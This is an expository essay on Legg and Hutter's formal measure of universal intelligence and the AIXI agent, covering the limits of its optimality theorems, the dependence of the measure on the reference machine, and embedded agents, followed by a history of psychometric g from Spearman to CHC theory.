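Legg and Hutter give a very low rank to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. Deep Blue does very well in only one environment, chess, which has a tiny weight in the score because describing it takes a fairly long program. It therefore ranks below the basic learner, even though it would beat that learner at chess.

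Legg gives a more extreme example, an agent that can only learn to predict endless 0s or endless 1s. It too outranks Deep Blue, because these sequences have much shorter programs than chess. If chess took 500 bits and endless 0s took 10, the 0s would count 2⁴⁹⁰ times as much. Legg admits that the result is counter-intuitive, but thinks it arises only with artificial, highly specialised machines. Anyone who can play chess can also learn to predict a row of 0s. He wrote in 2008 that, by this measure, AI research had gone backwards when it turned from simple general systems to powerful narrow ones.

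### AIXI and people

The agent with the highest score is a version of AIXI that doesn't discount rewards and considers only the environments in E. Adding up an agent's expected rewards with the weights 2^(−*K*(μ)) gives its expected reward in the mixture of these environments, and this version of AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises that reward. No future machine can therefore score higher, however good its hardware. But because this result follows from the definitions, it isn't evidence that Υ measures intelligence or that AIXI has it.

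Legg and Hutter don't know how people would rank on this measure. A person should quickly find the pattern in a very simple environment. How well people would do in more complex ones is hard to predict, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and the observations in E need not resemble anything a person has ever seen. Legg and Hutter think people might score no higher than some learning algorithms, and leave the question to experiments.

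### Look-up tables and the Chinese room

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation. The machine looks up every reply in an enormous table and does no thinking. Block took this to show that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence.

Legg and Hutter accept that the objection applies to their measure as much as to any other test of behaviour. They answer that they don't care how an agent works inside, provided it succeeds in a wide range of environments. The formula doesn't exclude look-up tables. If the set of possible signals is finite, a finite table could copy AIXI's choices for the first *n* cycles. For a large enough *n*, the table's score would be arbitrarily close to the maximum, because the total reward is limited and, on average, little of it remains after cycle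 *n*.

Some researchers want to consider a machine's internal workings, which Υ does not take into account. David Dowe proposed that the Turing test also require the machine to hold its knowledge in compressed form, which would rule out Block's table. Ricardo Gudwin would examine the system's architecture and algorithms.

John Searle's Chinese room raises a similar problem. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, so the room seems to understand a language that he doesn't. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects performance in some environment, Υ already reflects it, since Υ covers all well-defined environments. They see no practical importance in understanding that doesn't affect performance in any environment. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these exist.

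This is a consistent position for people who want to build useful machines. It doesn't refute Block or Searle, who asked what it takes to be intelligent or to understand and would not accept that the answer must be observable in performance.

### No Free Lunch

The "No Free Lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready show that all search methods do equally well on average when every possible problem is given equal weight. In prediction, for example, half of all binary sequences of a given length that begin with 0101 continue with 0 and half with 1, so a predictor that expects the pattern to continue is right no more often than one that expects it to break. Bruce Edmonds argued from these theorems that a universal measure of intelligence is impossible.

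Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which Υ doesn't use. They are correct, but this means the scores depend heavily on the weights. With equal weights over those sequences, every predictor would get the same score. The preference for simple environments allows one agent to count as more intelligent than another, yet it is missing from the informal definition.

They leave open whether some other theorem might limit the scores of computable agents. Legg had already proved a related limit for prediction in 2006. Any program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be complex, so a very simple program cannot be extremely general.

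### Limited time and computing power

Many researchers think intelligence partly means doing well with limited resources. Ray Kurzweil's definition requires the best use of limited resources, including time, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote of appropriate behaviour within limits of speed and complexity. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang argues that a good definition should be close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible.

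Legg and Hutter consider a clause about resources either unnecessary or wrong. If limits are unavoidable, every real agent is subject to them anyway. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had resources to spare. Legg and Hutter also argue that people don't usually judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

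The rat example is a good argument against dividing an agent's score by the size of its brain. It is a weaker argument against Wang, who holds that intelligence means working with limited resources. By his definition, AIXI would not be intelligent at all, because it never runs short of computing power.

Υ rewards learning from little data, because an agent that needs fewer cycles to find the pattern collects more reward. But it does not count the time spent on each cycle. The environment waits for the agent's move, so a machine that thinks for a century before each action gets the same score as one that makes the same choices in a second. Ben Goertzel has proposed one measure of how well an agent achieves its goals and another that adjusts this for the computing resources it used. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post with comments, includes his description of both.

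### Reward as the only way to express a goal

In this framework, every agent's goal is to collect reward. One objection is that intelligent beings choose their own goals. Legg doubts that people do so at the deepest level. Someone may decide to become a scientist or a rock star, but the decision may come from an inherited drive for status, which improved our ancestors' chances of having children. He notes that such explanations are controversial and doesn't try to defend them. He thinks it is probably good if people set the goals for machines.

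The next difficulty is where the reward comes from. Rewards don't come directly from the universe. In people, for example, the brain produces the pain of touching something hot. But if agents controlled their own rewards, the perfect agent would just give itself the maximum constantly, like a person on a perfect drug. Legg and Hutter (2006) say in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that the most accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that issues rewards based on the environment's state. They merge the goal system with the environment to keep the formula simple. Including a goal system also answers the objection that no real world limits an agent's total reward to 1, because the limit is then part of the goal system.

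*Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests replacing rewards with utility functions, which assign a value to states of the world. It proposes averaging over many utility functions so that one could score an agent without knowing what it wants. A commenter objects that an agent usually can't observe the complete state of the world. The post also proposes updating the weights with data from our own universe, since Υ includes many environments inconsistent with our universe. That would make the score more relevant to life on Earth but less universal.

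A low score may also mean that the agent had no interest in the reward. Legg gives the example of a child who rushes through an IQ test to go out and play. He also mentions Stephen Hawking, who without his wheelchair and speech computer could have achieved very little but would have been no less intelligent. He argues that calling an agent intelligent means it would do well in some reasonable set-up, such as with a bribe for the child or an oral test for a blind person. This is how people normally use the word, but the formula doesn't define a reasonable set-up, so the tester has to choose one.

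### Is the formula forced or chosen?

The 2007 article moves from the psychologists' definitions to the formula, but the formula's main idea came first. Hutter had already ranked agents in a way that reflected the equations for AIXI, and Υ derives from that ranking. Legg acknowledges that the ranking puts AIXI first by construction and that calling it a ranking of intelligence needs a separate argument, so he starts again from the definitions.

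With infinitely many environments, some have to count for more than others. Occam's razor is a reason to favour the simple ones, but it doesn't determine by how much. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program because a bit has two possible values. Dividing the weight by four would also favour simple environments and keep the total finite, but the resulting score could rank agents differently and put a different agent at the top.

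Legg and Hutter also considered discounting future rewards by multiplying the reward in cycle *i* by 1/*i*². This makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older, much as people might plan for about as many years as they have lived. They preferred the limit on total reward because it is simpler and more general.

Legg and Hutter don't claim that their definition is the only correct one. In their collection of definitions, they concede that it is difficult to call any definition objectively correct, though some are more precise and general than others. Legg compares intelligence with energy. Physicists don't need to change their definition of energy just because someone who feels full of energy on a spring morning means something slightly different by the word.

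He also compares it with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity that would allow significant compression. Nobody can check for every regularity, so people run many statistical tests, and a sequence that passes them all may still hide a pattern. Legg thinks researchers should treat intelligence the same way, by keeping the ideal definition and improving the tests. The comparison is weak in one respect, because changing the reference machine can change which of two agents has the higher Υ but never makes a random infinite sequence non-random.

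## What the theorems prove, and where they fail

Hutter's case for AIXI rests mainly on theorems. A theorem is certain once we accept its definitions, so the main task is to check what each theorem covers. For AIXI, that coverage depends on which environments the agent might face, how it weighs future rewards and which reference machine defines its prior.

### What Hutter proved

AIXI by definition has the highest expected reward under its own prior, and the same would hold if that prior favoured absurd environments.

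Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* also proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property is defined without reference to the weights. If such an agent existed, its weighted average would be higher than AIXI's, because every environment has a positive weight. This is impossible because AIXI is defined as an agent that maximizes that average.

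A rival can still beat AIXI in some environments if it does worse in others. Hutter also limited these trades with a result called balanced Pareto optimality, which shows that the rival's total weighted gains never exceed its total weighted losses. The limit is loose for complex environments. A rival that loses 0.001 in one 10-bit environment could gain up to 2¹⁰ times as much, or about 1, in a 20-bit environment, so the result sets no limit there if rewards can't total more than 1.

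Neither property guarantees that AIXI will ever do well in the environment it is actually in. The self-optimising theorem comes closer. An agent is self-optimising for a set of environments if, as its lifetime grows, its average reward per cycle approaches the best possible in each of them. Hutter proved that if any agent at all is self-optimising for a set, then so is the agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of that set. (Strictly, this concerns a series of agents that plan for longer and longer lives. A second version covers a single agent with discounted rewards.)

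The proof compares shortfalls, the amounts by which agents miss the best possible average reward. The mixture agent has the highest weighted average reward, so its weighted average shortfall is no larger than the rival's. The mixture agent's shortfall in the true environment, times that environment's weight, is one term of this average and can't exceed the average itself. If the true environment has a weight of 1/1,000 and the rival's weighted average shortfall is one millionth, the mixture agent's shortfall in the true environment is at most 1/1,000. As lifetimes grow, the rival's shortfall goes to zero, and so does the mixture agent's.

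The theorem therefore applies only where some self-optimising agent exists. One example is the set of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the current one and the agent's action. The process is ergodic if some way of acting visits every state repeatedly, so that no mistake is permanent. An agent can act at random for the first part of its life, estimate the odds from the results and then follow the best plan for those estimates. Its average shortfall is at most proportional to one over the cube root of its lifetime, so a life a thousand times as long lowers this limit by a factor of ten. With discounting, the agent also has to look further ahead as it ages. Discounting by 1/*k*² meets this condition, but the popular geometric discounting doesn't.

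The set of all computable environments doesn't meet the condition. In one of them, going left at the first step brings a reward of 1 forever and going right brings 0 forever. In another, the rewards are swapped. AIXI's prior includes both environments, and no agent can do well in both.

In every computable environment, AIXI learns to predict the reward it will get by following its own policy. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites an earlier proof that this estimate converges to the true value. The guarantee doesn't extend to actions that AIXI never takes.

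### How AIXI can stop exploring too soon

A fairer test compares an agent with the best that any agent could still achieve from its present position, so that it isn't blamed for guessing wrong between left and right before it has seen anything. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its performance and that best shrinks to zero in every environment. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero in every environment. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough.

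Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in all computable environments. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can be suboptimal, and extended the result to infinite horizons and any prior fixed in advance.

A choice between two levers illustrates the problem. The safe lever always gives 0.5. The other gives 0, but in some environments ten pulls in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every later pull. Suppose the agent uses a discount factor of 0.95 and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. Staying with the safe lever is worth 0.5. Pulling the other lever ten times is worth about 0.6 if there is an unlockable reward and 0.3 if there isn't, because the agent then goes back to the safe lever. Trying the other lever is therefore better only if the agent puts the probability of an unlockable reward above about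 67 per cent. An agent that puts it at 60 per cent will pull the safe lever for ever. The safe lever gives 0.5 in either case, so the agent never gets evidence that could change its estimate.

The key step in Orseau's proof, as Lattimore and Hutter describe it, is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. One can then write a computable environment that agrees with everything AIXI has seen, but where actions it will no longer take lead to a better reward.

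Lattimore and Hutter use the same idea to prove that no deterministic agent, Bayesian or not, can be strongly optimal in every computable environment, at least if a program can compute the discount function. In an environment where going up always gives a reward of 0.5 and going down gives 0, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop going down for long runs, because each run would open a gap. A second environment is the same, except that a long enough run of going down after that point leads to a reward of 1 for ever. The agent never finds this reward, so its gap is always at least 1/4.

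Weakly optimal agents exist under geometric discounting, but none of them is a deterministic program. For any deterministic program, one can write an environment that runs it to compute its next action and rewards only the other actions. The agent then earns 0 in every cycle when it could have earned 1. Under some discount functions, even an incomputable agent cannot be weakly optimal. With 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), for example, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, so it must explore for longer and longer stretches, and the reward lost to exploring never becomes negligible.

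### Priors that lock AIXI into a bad policy

AIXI can perform much worse with a bad prior. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and add one environment to the usual mixture. The new environment behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent deviates, it enters what they call hell, where the reward is 0 forever. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. The result is a "dogmatic prior".

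If ε is 0.01, the new environment starts out 100 times as probable as all the others combined. Following the policy never changes this ratio, because both sides make identical predictions. If AIXI departs from the policy, it expects at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, even if every environment other than hell would give it the maximum. It therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 of the maximum from doing so. The prior still counts as universal, because every computable environment has a positive weight.

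The policy can be very poor and still stay above this threshold. For example, in a game that gives a reward of 1 for each bit predicted correctly, a policy that gets only every third bit right earns a third of the maximum, less than the half that random guessing would earn. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI predicts just as badly and never improves.

Another prior, the "indifference prior", gives an agent with a finite lifetime no reason to prefer one action to another. If there are two possible actions, the reference machine begins each program with one random bit for every cycle of the agent's life. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the two actions in that cycle. All patterns of swaps are equally likely, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. This works only for a lifetime fixed in advance, and an agent that lived longer would again have preferences. *Nonparametric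 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXI*tl*, a computable variant of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, from taking any action.

AIXI remains Pareto optimal with all of these priors, but Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is Pareto optimal in the set of all computable environments. Suppose that a challenger does at least as well as some agent everywhere and better somewhere. The two must choose differently after some history. One of the computable environments replays that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the agent's choice and 0 forever after any other. The challenger does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. Even an agent that never does anything is therefore Pareto optimal. The environment in the proof is so simple that the result also holds for much smaller sets of environments.

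### Why the reference machine matters so much

Υ is an agent's expected reward in the universal mixture, so changing the prior changes the score too. Leike and Hutter use a version of Υ that discounts rewards and includes a slightly larger set of environments. They show that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when scored on the original reference machine.

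Changing only the reference machine used for scoring can also give AIXI a score near 0. The new machine can give a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which AIXI's usual first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The same construction works against any agent whose first action is certain. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable reference machine.

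The invariance theorem does not prevent this. It limits the reference machine's effect on complexity to the length of a translation program, or interpreter, but complexity is an exponent in the weights. A 100-bit interpreter therefore allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Suppose environment A rewards going left and B rewards going right. On one machine, A takes 10 bits to describe and B takes 60, so A counts 2⁵⁰ times as much as B. On another, A takes 110 bits and B still takes 60, so B counts 2⁵⁰ times as much as A. If these were the only environments, an agent that always goes left would get almost the highest possible score on the first machine and almost the lowest on the second.

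A predictor's errors still shrink toward zero after such a change, because the data keep coming whatever it predicts. An agent's choices determine what data it gets, so it may never collect the evidence that would correct its prior. The score is even more sensitive to such a change, because it uses the starting weights directly.

The interpreter can be short. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine behind a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 can run the original machine's programs with only 7 extra bits each. This difference would barely affect a predictor's performance, but it can make AIXI do nothing for its entire lifetime.

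### Possible repairs

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and many people's first reaction is that nobody would choose them. But rejecting a machine as unnatural requires a definition of "natural". In 2010, Markus Müller tried to provide one using a random process that moves from one universal machine to another, with probabilities that depend on how long an interpreter each move requires. If the process settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent on each machine would rank the machines without favouring any in advance, but Müller proved that no such pattern exists.

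One could instead require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard machine. This limits the damage, but someone must still choose the standard, and the 7-bit example shows that a short interpreter in one direction doesn't prevent dogmatism. The interpreter in the other direction mainly has to describe the standard machine and the policy to be enforced, and a policy such as "do nothing" adds very little to its length.

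Adding exploration is a more effective remedy. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with bursts of exploration, is weakly asymptotically optimal for any reference machine. Another method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred would pick an environment other than the extra one, so the agent would eventually break the rule and find out whether hell exists.

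If hell exists, the agent stays there for ever. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Asymptotic optimality doesn't penalise this, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible, and in hell every policy is equally good. An agent can therefore fail the test by avoiding a lever that might be fatal, even though one that pulls the lever and dies can pass. AIXI's refusal to explore may sometimes be wiser, depending on how likely the danger really is.

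The remaining option is to restrict the set of environments. In ergodic Markov decision processes every mistake can be repaired, and an agent that looks further and further ahead learns to act optimally whatever weights its prior gives these processes. But people, animals and robots can die, so their world is not ergodic. Restricting the set would also give up the claim to universality that distinguishes Υ from an ordinary test.

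Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the reference machine, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless describe Universal AI, the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence, as well understood. Both judgements are defensible, since much of what theorists now understand about AIXI is the limits of its guarantees.

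### The objection to Occam's razor

Even with a natural reference machine, someone might ask why simple environments should be more likely than complex ones. The econometricians Dominitz and Manski raise this objection in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor.

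The first objection is that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once a reference machine is chosen, but which of two environments is simpler can depend on the machine, so the choice brings back much of the vagueness.

They mainly object that they know of no serious reason to believe simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They argue that simple and complex things exist side by side in nature. Particles form molecules and galaxies, for example, and people form families, firms and nations. These examples aren't decisive, because simple laws can produce complicated results, and a short program may be enough to generate a galaxy.

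Dominitz and Manski also discuss a different defence of the razor from machine learning theory, where researchers prefer simple models because they are easier to compute with and their predictions are more accurate on new data. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, whom they quote, stresses that this argument doesn't depend on the truth being simple. It supports using simple models as tools, but justifying the weights in Υ requires a reason to expect simple environments.

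Dominitz and Manski ask why scientists should pick one hypothesis when several fit the data, instead of reporting what each predicts. This further criticism applies less well to Hutter, because Solomonoff's method keeps every hypothesis that fits. But the method then adds up their predictions with fixed weights, and Dominitz and Manski are generally suspicious of such weights when there is little credible basis for choosing them.

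Dominitz and Manski divide the decision into two steps. The decision maker first discards any action if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. This is the Pareto criterion, and it eliminates no agent when the possible states are all computable environments. The decision maker then chooses among the remaining actions. Dominitz and Manski hold that there is no single best way to do this, only reasonable ones. On this view, Υ is one reasonable way to choose, and a different set of weights would give another.

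Much of their work concerns problems that more data of the same kind can't solve. Polls don't reveal the opinions of people who refuse to answer, however many others reply, and a medical trial can't show how a patient who took drug A would have done on drug B. Similarly, an agent that pulls only the safe lever will learn nothing about the other lever from a million more pulls, so its decision depends entirely on assumptions it started with.

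### What no computer can calculate

No program can compute AIXI's choices, but there are degrees of incomputability. Kolmogorov complexity, for example, is incomputable but "limit computable". A program can run all candidate programs in parallel and keep track of the shortest one that has produced a given string so far. This record eventually becomes correct and stays correct, although one generally can't tell when that has happened.

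*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI isn't even limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's action. It also proves that AIXI becomes limit computable if its expected reward is allowed to fall short of the best by a small amount ε. One reason for the difference is that exact AIXI has to choose between actions whose values may be equal or almost equal, and a program that approximates those values may switch between the actions forever. The approximate version can settle on either action when the values are close enough.

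A limit-computable agent is still unusable, because it can't determine when its calculation is good enough to act on. A look-up table of AIXI's early choices would be computable, but knowing that such a table exists doesn't help anyone find it.

### Agents that are part of their world

Because AIXI is incomputable, its guarantees also don't cover games against another AIXI. A Bayesian learner's guarantees depend on a "grain of truth", which means that the true environment is among its hypotheses and has a positive weight. AIXI's hypotheses don't include incomputable opponents, so they don't include a second AIXI. Adding AIXI to the hypotheses would produce a new agent with a larger set, and the new agent would again be missing from its own set.

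*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines two ideas to get round this. One is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can themselves consult the device. It may answer at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. A set of hypotheses can then include agents that use the same set. The other is self-prediction. AIXI treats its own actions as free choices and predicts only how the environment responds, while an embedded agent also predicts its own actions, as part of a universe that contains it.

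An embedded agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. This matters in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the twin does, so it is the rational choice in standard game theory. But if the agent thinks the twin will make the same choice as it does with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is then better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

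This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would most like to learn it had taken. Philosophers disagree about it, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the twin's. The paper adds an argument based on the universal prior, which gives simpler universes higher probability. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, since one description can cover both. An agent using this prior will therefore expect others to be somewhat similar to itself, even before observing them.

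The main result about groups is that embedded agents with a grain of truth end up close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody tries, so the problem of exploration remains. The framework also does not provide a new version of Υ, because Legg and Hutter score every agent in the same environments, and a game against a copy of oneself is a different environment for each agent.

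### Rewards, death and ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* addresses a problem that arises when a general utility function replaces rewards. Some programs in the universal mixture stop making predictions at some point, so their probabilities for what comes next add up to less than 1. No algorithm can find and remove all of these programs. With ordinary rewards, one can count the missing part as zero. But a utility function may assign a value to a complete history, so one must also decide what value to give a history that breaks off.

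The missing probability could be the chance that the agent dies. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a risky one has a 50 per cent chance of giving 2 and otherwise ends the interaction with no reward. If successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4 and so on, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3.

The missing probability could also represent ignorance about what happens next. The paper then considers every way of completing the probabilities and uses the Choquet integral, which in effect assumes the least favourable one. If rewards are never negative, the worst continuation gives no further reward, so the value is the same as under the death interpretation. The two interpretations can differ when death is worse than any life the agent might have had. The ignorance interpretation also has slightly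 better computability properties, but it still doesn't yield an agent that a computer could run.

### A universal agent without a model of the world

AIXI and the universal agents that followed it all predict how the environment will respond and plan accordingly. Much of practical reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, skips this step and estimates directly how much reward each action will bring. *A Model-Free Universal AI* applies this approach to the general theory with an agent called AIQI.

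AIQI keeps a history of its actions, observations and rewards, and at regular intervals adds the discounted reward that followed an earlier action over a fixed number of cycles. It has to leave gaps between these entries because it doesn't yet know the results of recent actions. A Bayesian mixture learns from this history to predict how much reward would follow each possible next action. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small probability it picks one at random.

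Because of this randomness, Lattimore and Hutter's result, which covers only deterministic agents, does not apply to AIQI. For any ε above zero, AIQI has settings with which its gap eventually stays within ε of zero in every environment that meets a grain-of-truth condition. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee this in all computable environments for any ε below 1/4.

In return, AIQI gives up one of AIXI's properties. Where self-optimising agents exist, AIXI would come to act optimally even if someone else had chosen all its earlier actions, but AIQI is not guaranteed to. The grain-of-truth condition is also hard to meet, because AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct forecast of its own future rewards, which depend on how AIQI behaves. The paper meets this condition with a reflective oracle, so the agent in its theorem is not an ordinary program either.

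A guarantee about the distant future can also have little practical use. Suppose AIQI faces the two levers, prefers the safe one and acts at random in 2 per cent of cycles. It then pulls the other lever in 1 per cent of cycles, so any given ten cycles have a one in 10²⁰ chance of producing the ten pulls that open the lock. At a billion cycles a second, opening the lock by chance would take thousands of years.

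## What correlations among test scores show in people and animals

Psychometricians study real people, rather than the agents in Hutter's theorems, which nobody can build, and most of their evidence for general intelligence consists of correlations between test scores. These correlations are almost always positive, even between tests that seem to have little in common, such as vocabulary and number puzzles. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

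### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman studied 123 people in 1904: 60 children at a village school in Berkshire, 37 boys at a preparatory school for Harrow, and 26 adults. He tested how well they could tell apart two tones, two shades of grey or two weights, though not everyone took every test. For each person, he looked for the smallest difference they could judge correctly about eight times out of ten.

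He didn't want to assume what intelligence was, so he used several estimates of it, including exam rankings, the same rankings adjusted for age, and teachers' impressions. To estimate common sense outside school, he asked the oldest village child to rank her classmates by sharpness. He then asked the second-oldest the same question. The second child came in as the first one left, so that neither knew the question beforehand.

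At the preparatory school, Spearman compared the boys' standing in four school subjects with their musical ability and their ability to tell tones apart.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

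All 15 correlations are positive. They form a hierarchy, in which Classics correlates most strongly with almost everything else, followed by French, English and mathematics. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they are "all variously saturated with some common fundamental Function".

Spearman also corrected for measurement error, which makes two measures correlate less than the abilities behind them. He divided the correlation between two groups of measures by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. In the village school, intelligence and sensory discrimination correlated at 0.38 on average. The intelligence rankings correlated with each other at 0.55 and the sensory rankings at 0.25. The corrected correlation is 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1. Spearman inferred that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination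 were the same thing.

To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the formula corrected this to 1.00, as it should have. This shows that the formula works when the errors are independent, as they are for two people shooting separately, but not that the errors in the school rankings were independent. With only 24 children, the correlations used in the formula were also imprecise. If the sensory rankings had correlated at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the corrected figure would have been 0.87.

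### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea leads to a simple model. Measure every score in standard deviations from the mean, and suppose that

score on a test = loading × *g* + a part specific to that test

The specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other, so two tests correlate only because both depend on *g*. Their correlation is the product of their loadings. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, a number series test 0.7 and a block puzzle 0.6, the correlations are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

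Factor analysis reverses this calculation, working out the loadings from the correlations. Here 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, the vocabulary test's loading. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, which is 64, 49 and 36 per cent for these three tests, or about half on average. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in real intelligence tests.

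Checking the single-factor model takes at least four tests, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. If a fourth test has a loading of 0.5, its correlations with the other three must be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 under the model. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two correlations in each split gives 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40, which all equal 0.168. Spearman later used differences between such products to test for a single factor. For the four school subjects in his 1904 table, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close but not equal.

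Jensen (1986) argued that *g* comes from the people tested and not from the method, because *g* factors from quite different test batteries correlate highly if each battery is large and varied. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which applies the same kind of analysis to AI models, cites correlations above 0.95 between *g* factors from independently built batteries.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had made another objection in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). When several factors are needed to reproduce a table of correlations, infinitely many sets of factors reproduce it equally well. An analyst can "rotate" a solution with a large general factor into one with, say, a verbal and a spatial factor and no general one. The American psychologist John Carroll, a specialist in factor analysis, disputed Gould's account in a retrospective review of the book (1995). Rotation can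 hide a general factor but can't change the correlations. If the analyst allows the verbal and spatial factors to correlate, they usually correlate positively, and the analyst can then extract a general factor from them.

### From one factor to a hierarchy

Spearman already knew that one factor did not fully explain the correlations. After his correction, Latin and French correlated at 0.86 rather than 1, so each language's pair of exams shared something that the other pair lacked. Later researchers added factors for groups of similar tests.

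Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, distinguished two broad abilities. Fluid ability is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as how to continue a number series. Crystallised ability is the knowledge and skill that people acquire from their culture, and a vocabulary test is the usual measure. Cattell's investment theory is that people use fluid ability to acquire crystallised ability.

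Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets for *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993). *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* (Oppong, 2020) reports that the data came from 19 countries and appeared between 1925 and 1987. Carroll (1994) described the result as a hierarchy with one general factor at the top, a small number of broad factors below it and perhaps 60 or 70 narrow ones at the bottom. He stressed that the single general factor was an empirical finding, since there might have been several.

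The broad factors include fluid and crystallised ability, short-term memory, visual and auditory processing, retrieval from long-term memory and speed. Carroll's model resembled one that Cattell had developed with John Horn, and the two models became known together as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. It now guides the design of most major intelligence tests given to one person at a time.

The name Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory suggests more agreement than there was. Horn rejected *g* as a statistical abstraction, while Carroll accepted it. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts that the test author Richard Woodcock proposed the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons, when two test batteries with overlapping teams were in development. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in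 the plural. Carroll's theory had eight broad abilities, while a later version described in *Giftedness* has 16.

Some critics think the evidence for the model is circular, because test makers used the theory to design a battery and then used the battery's results to confirm the theory. McGrew accepts this criticism of the early evidence but points to later independent support. One analysis of six test batteries, with data from more than 3,900 people, supported the model's classification of 65 out of 66 tests.

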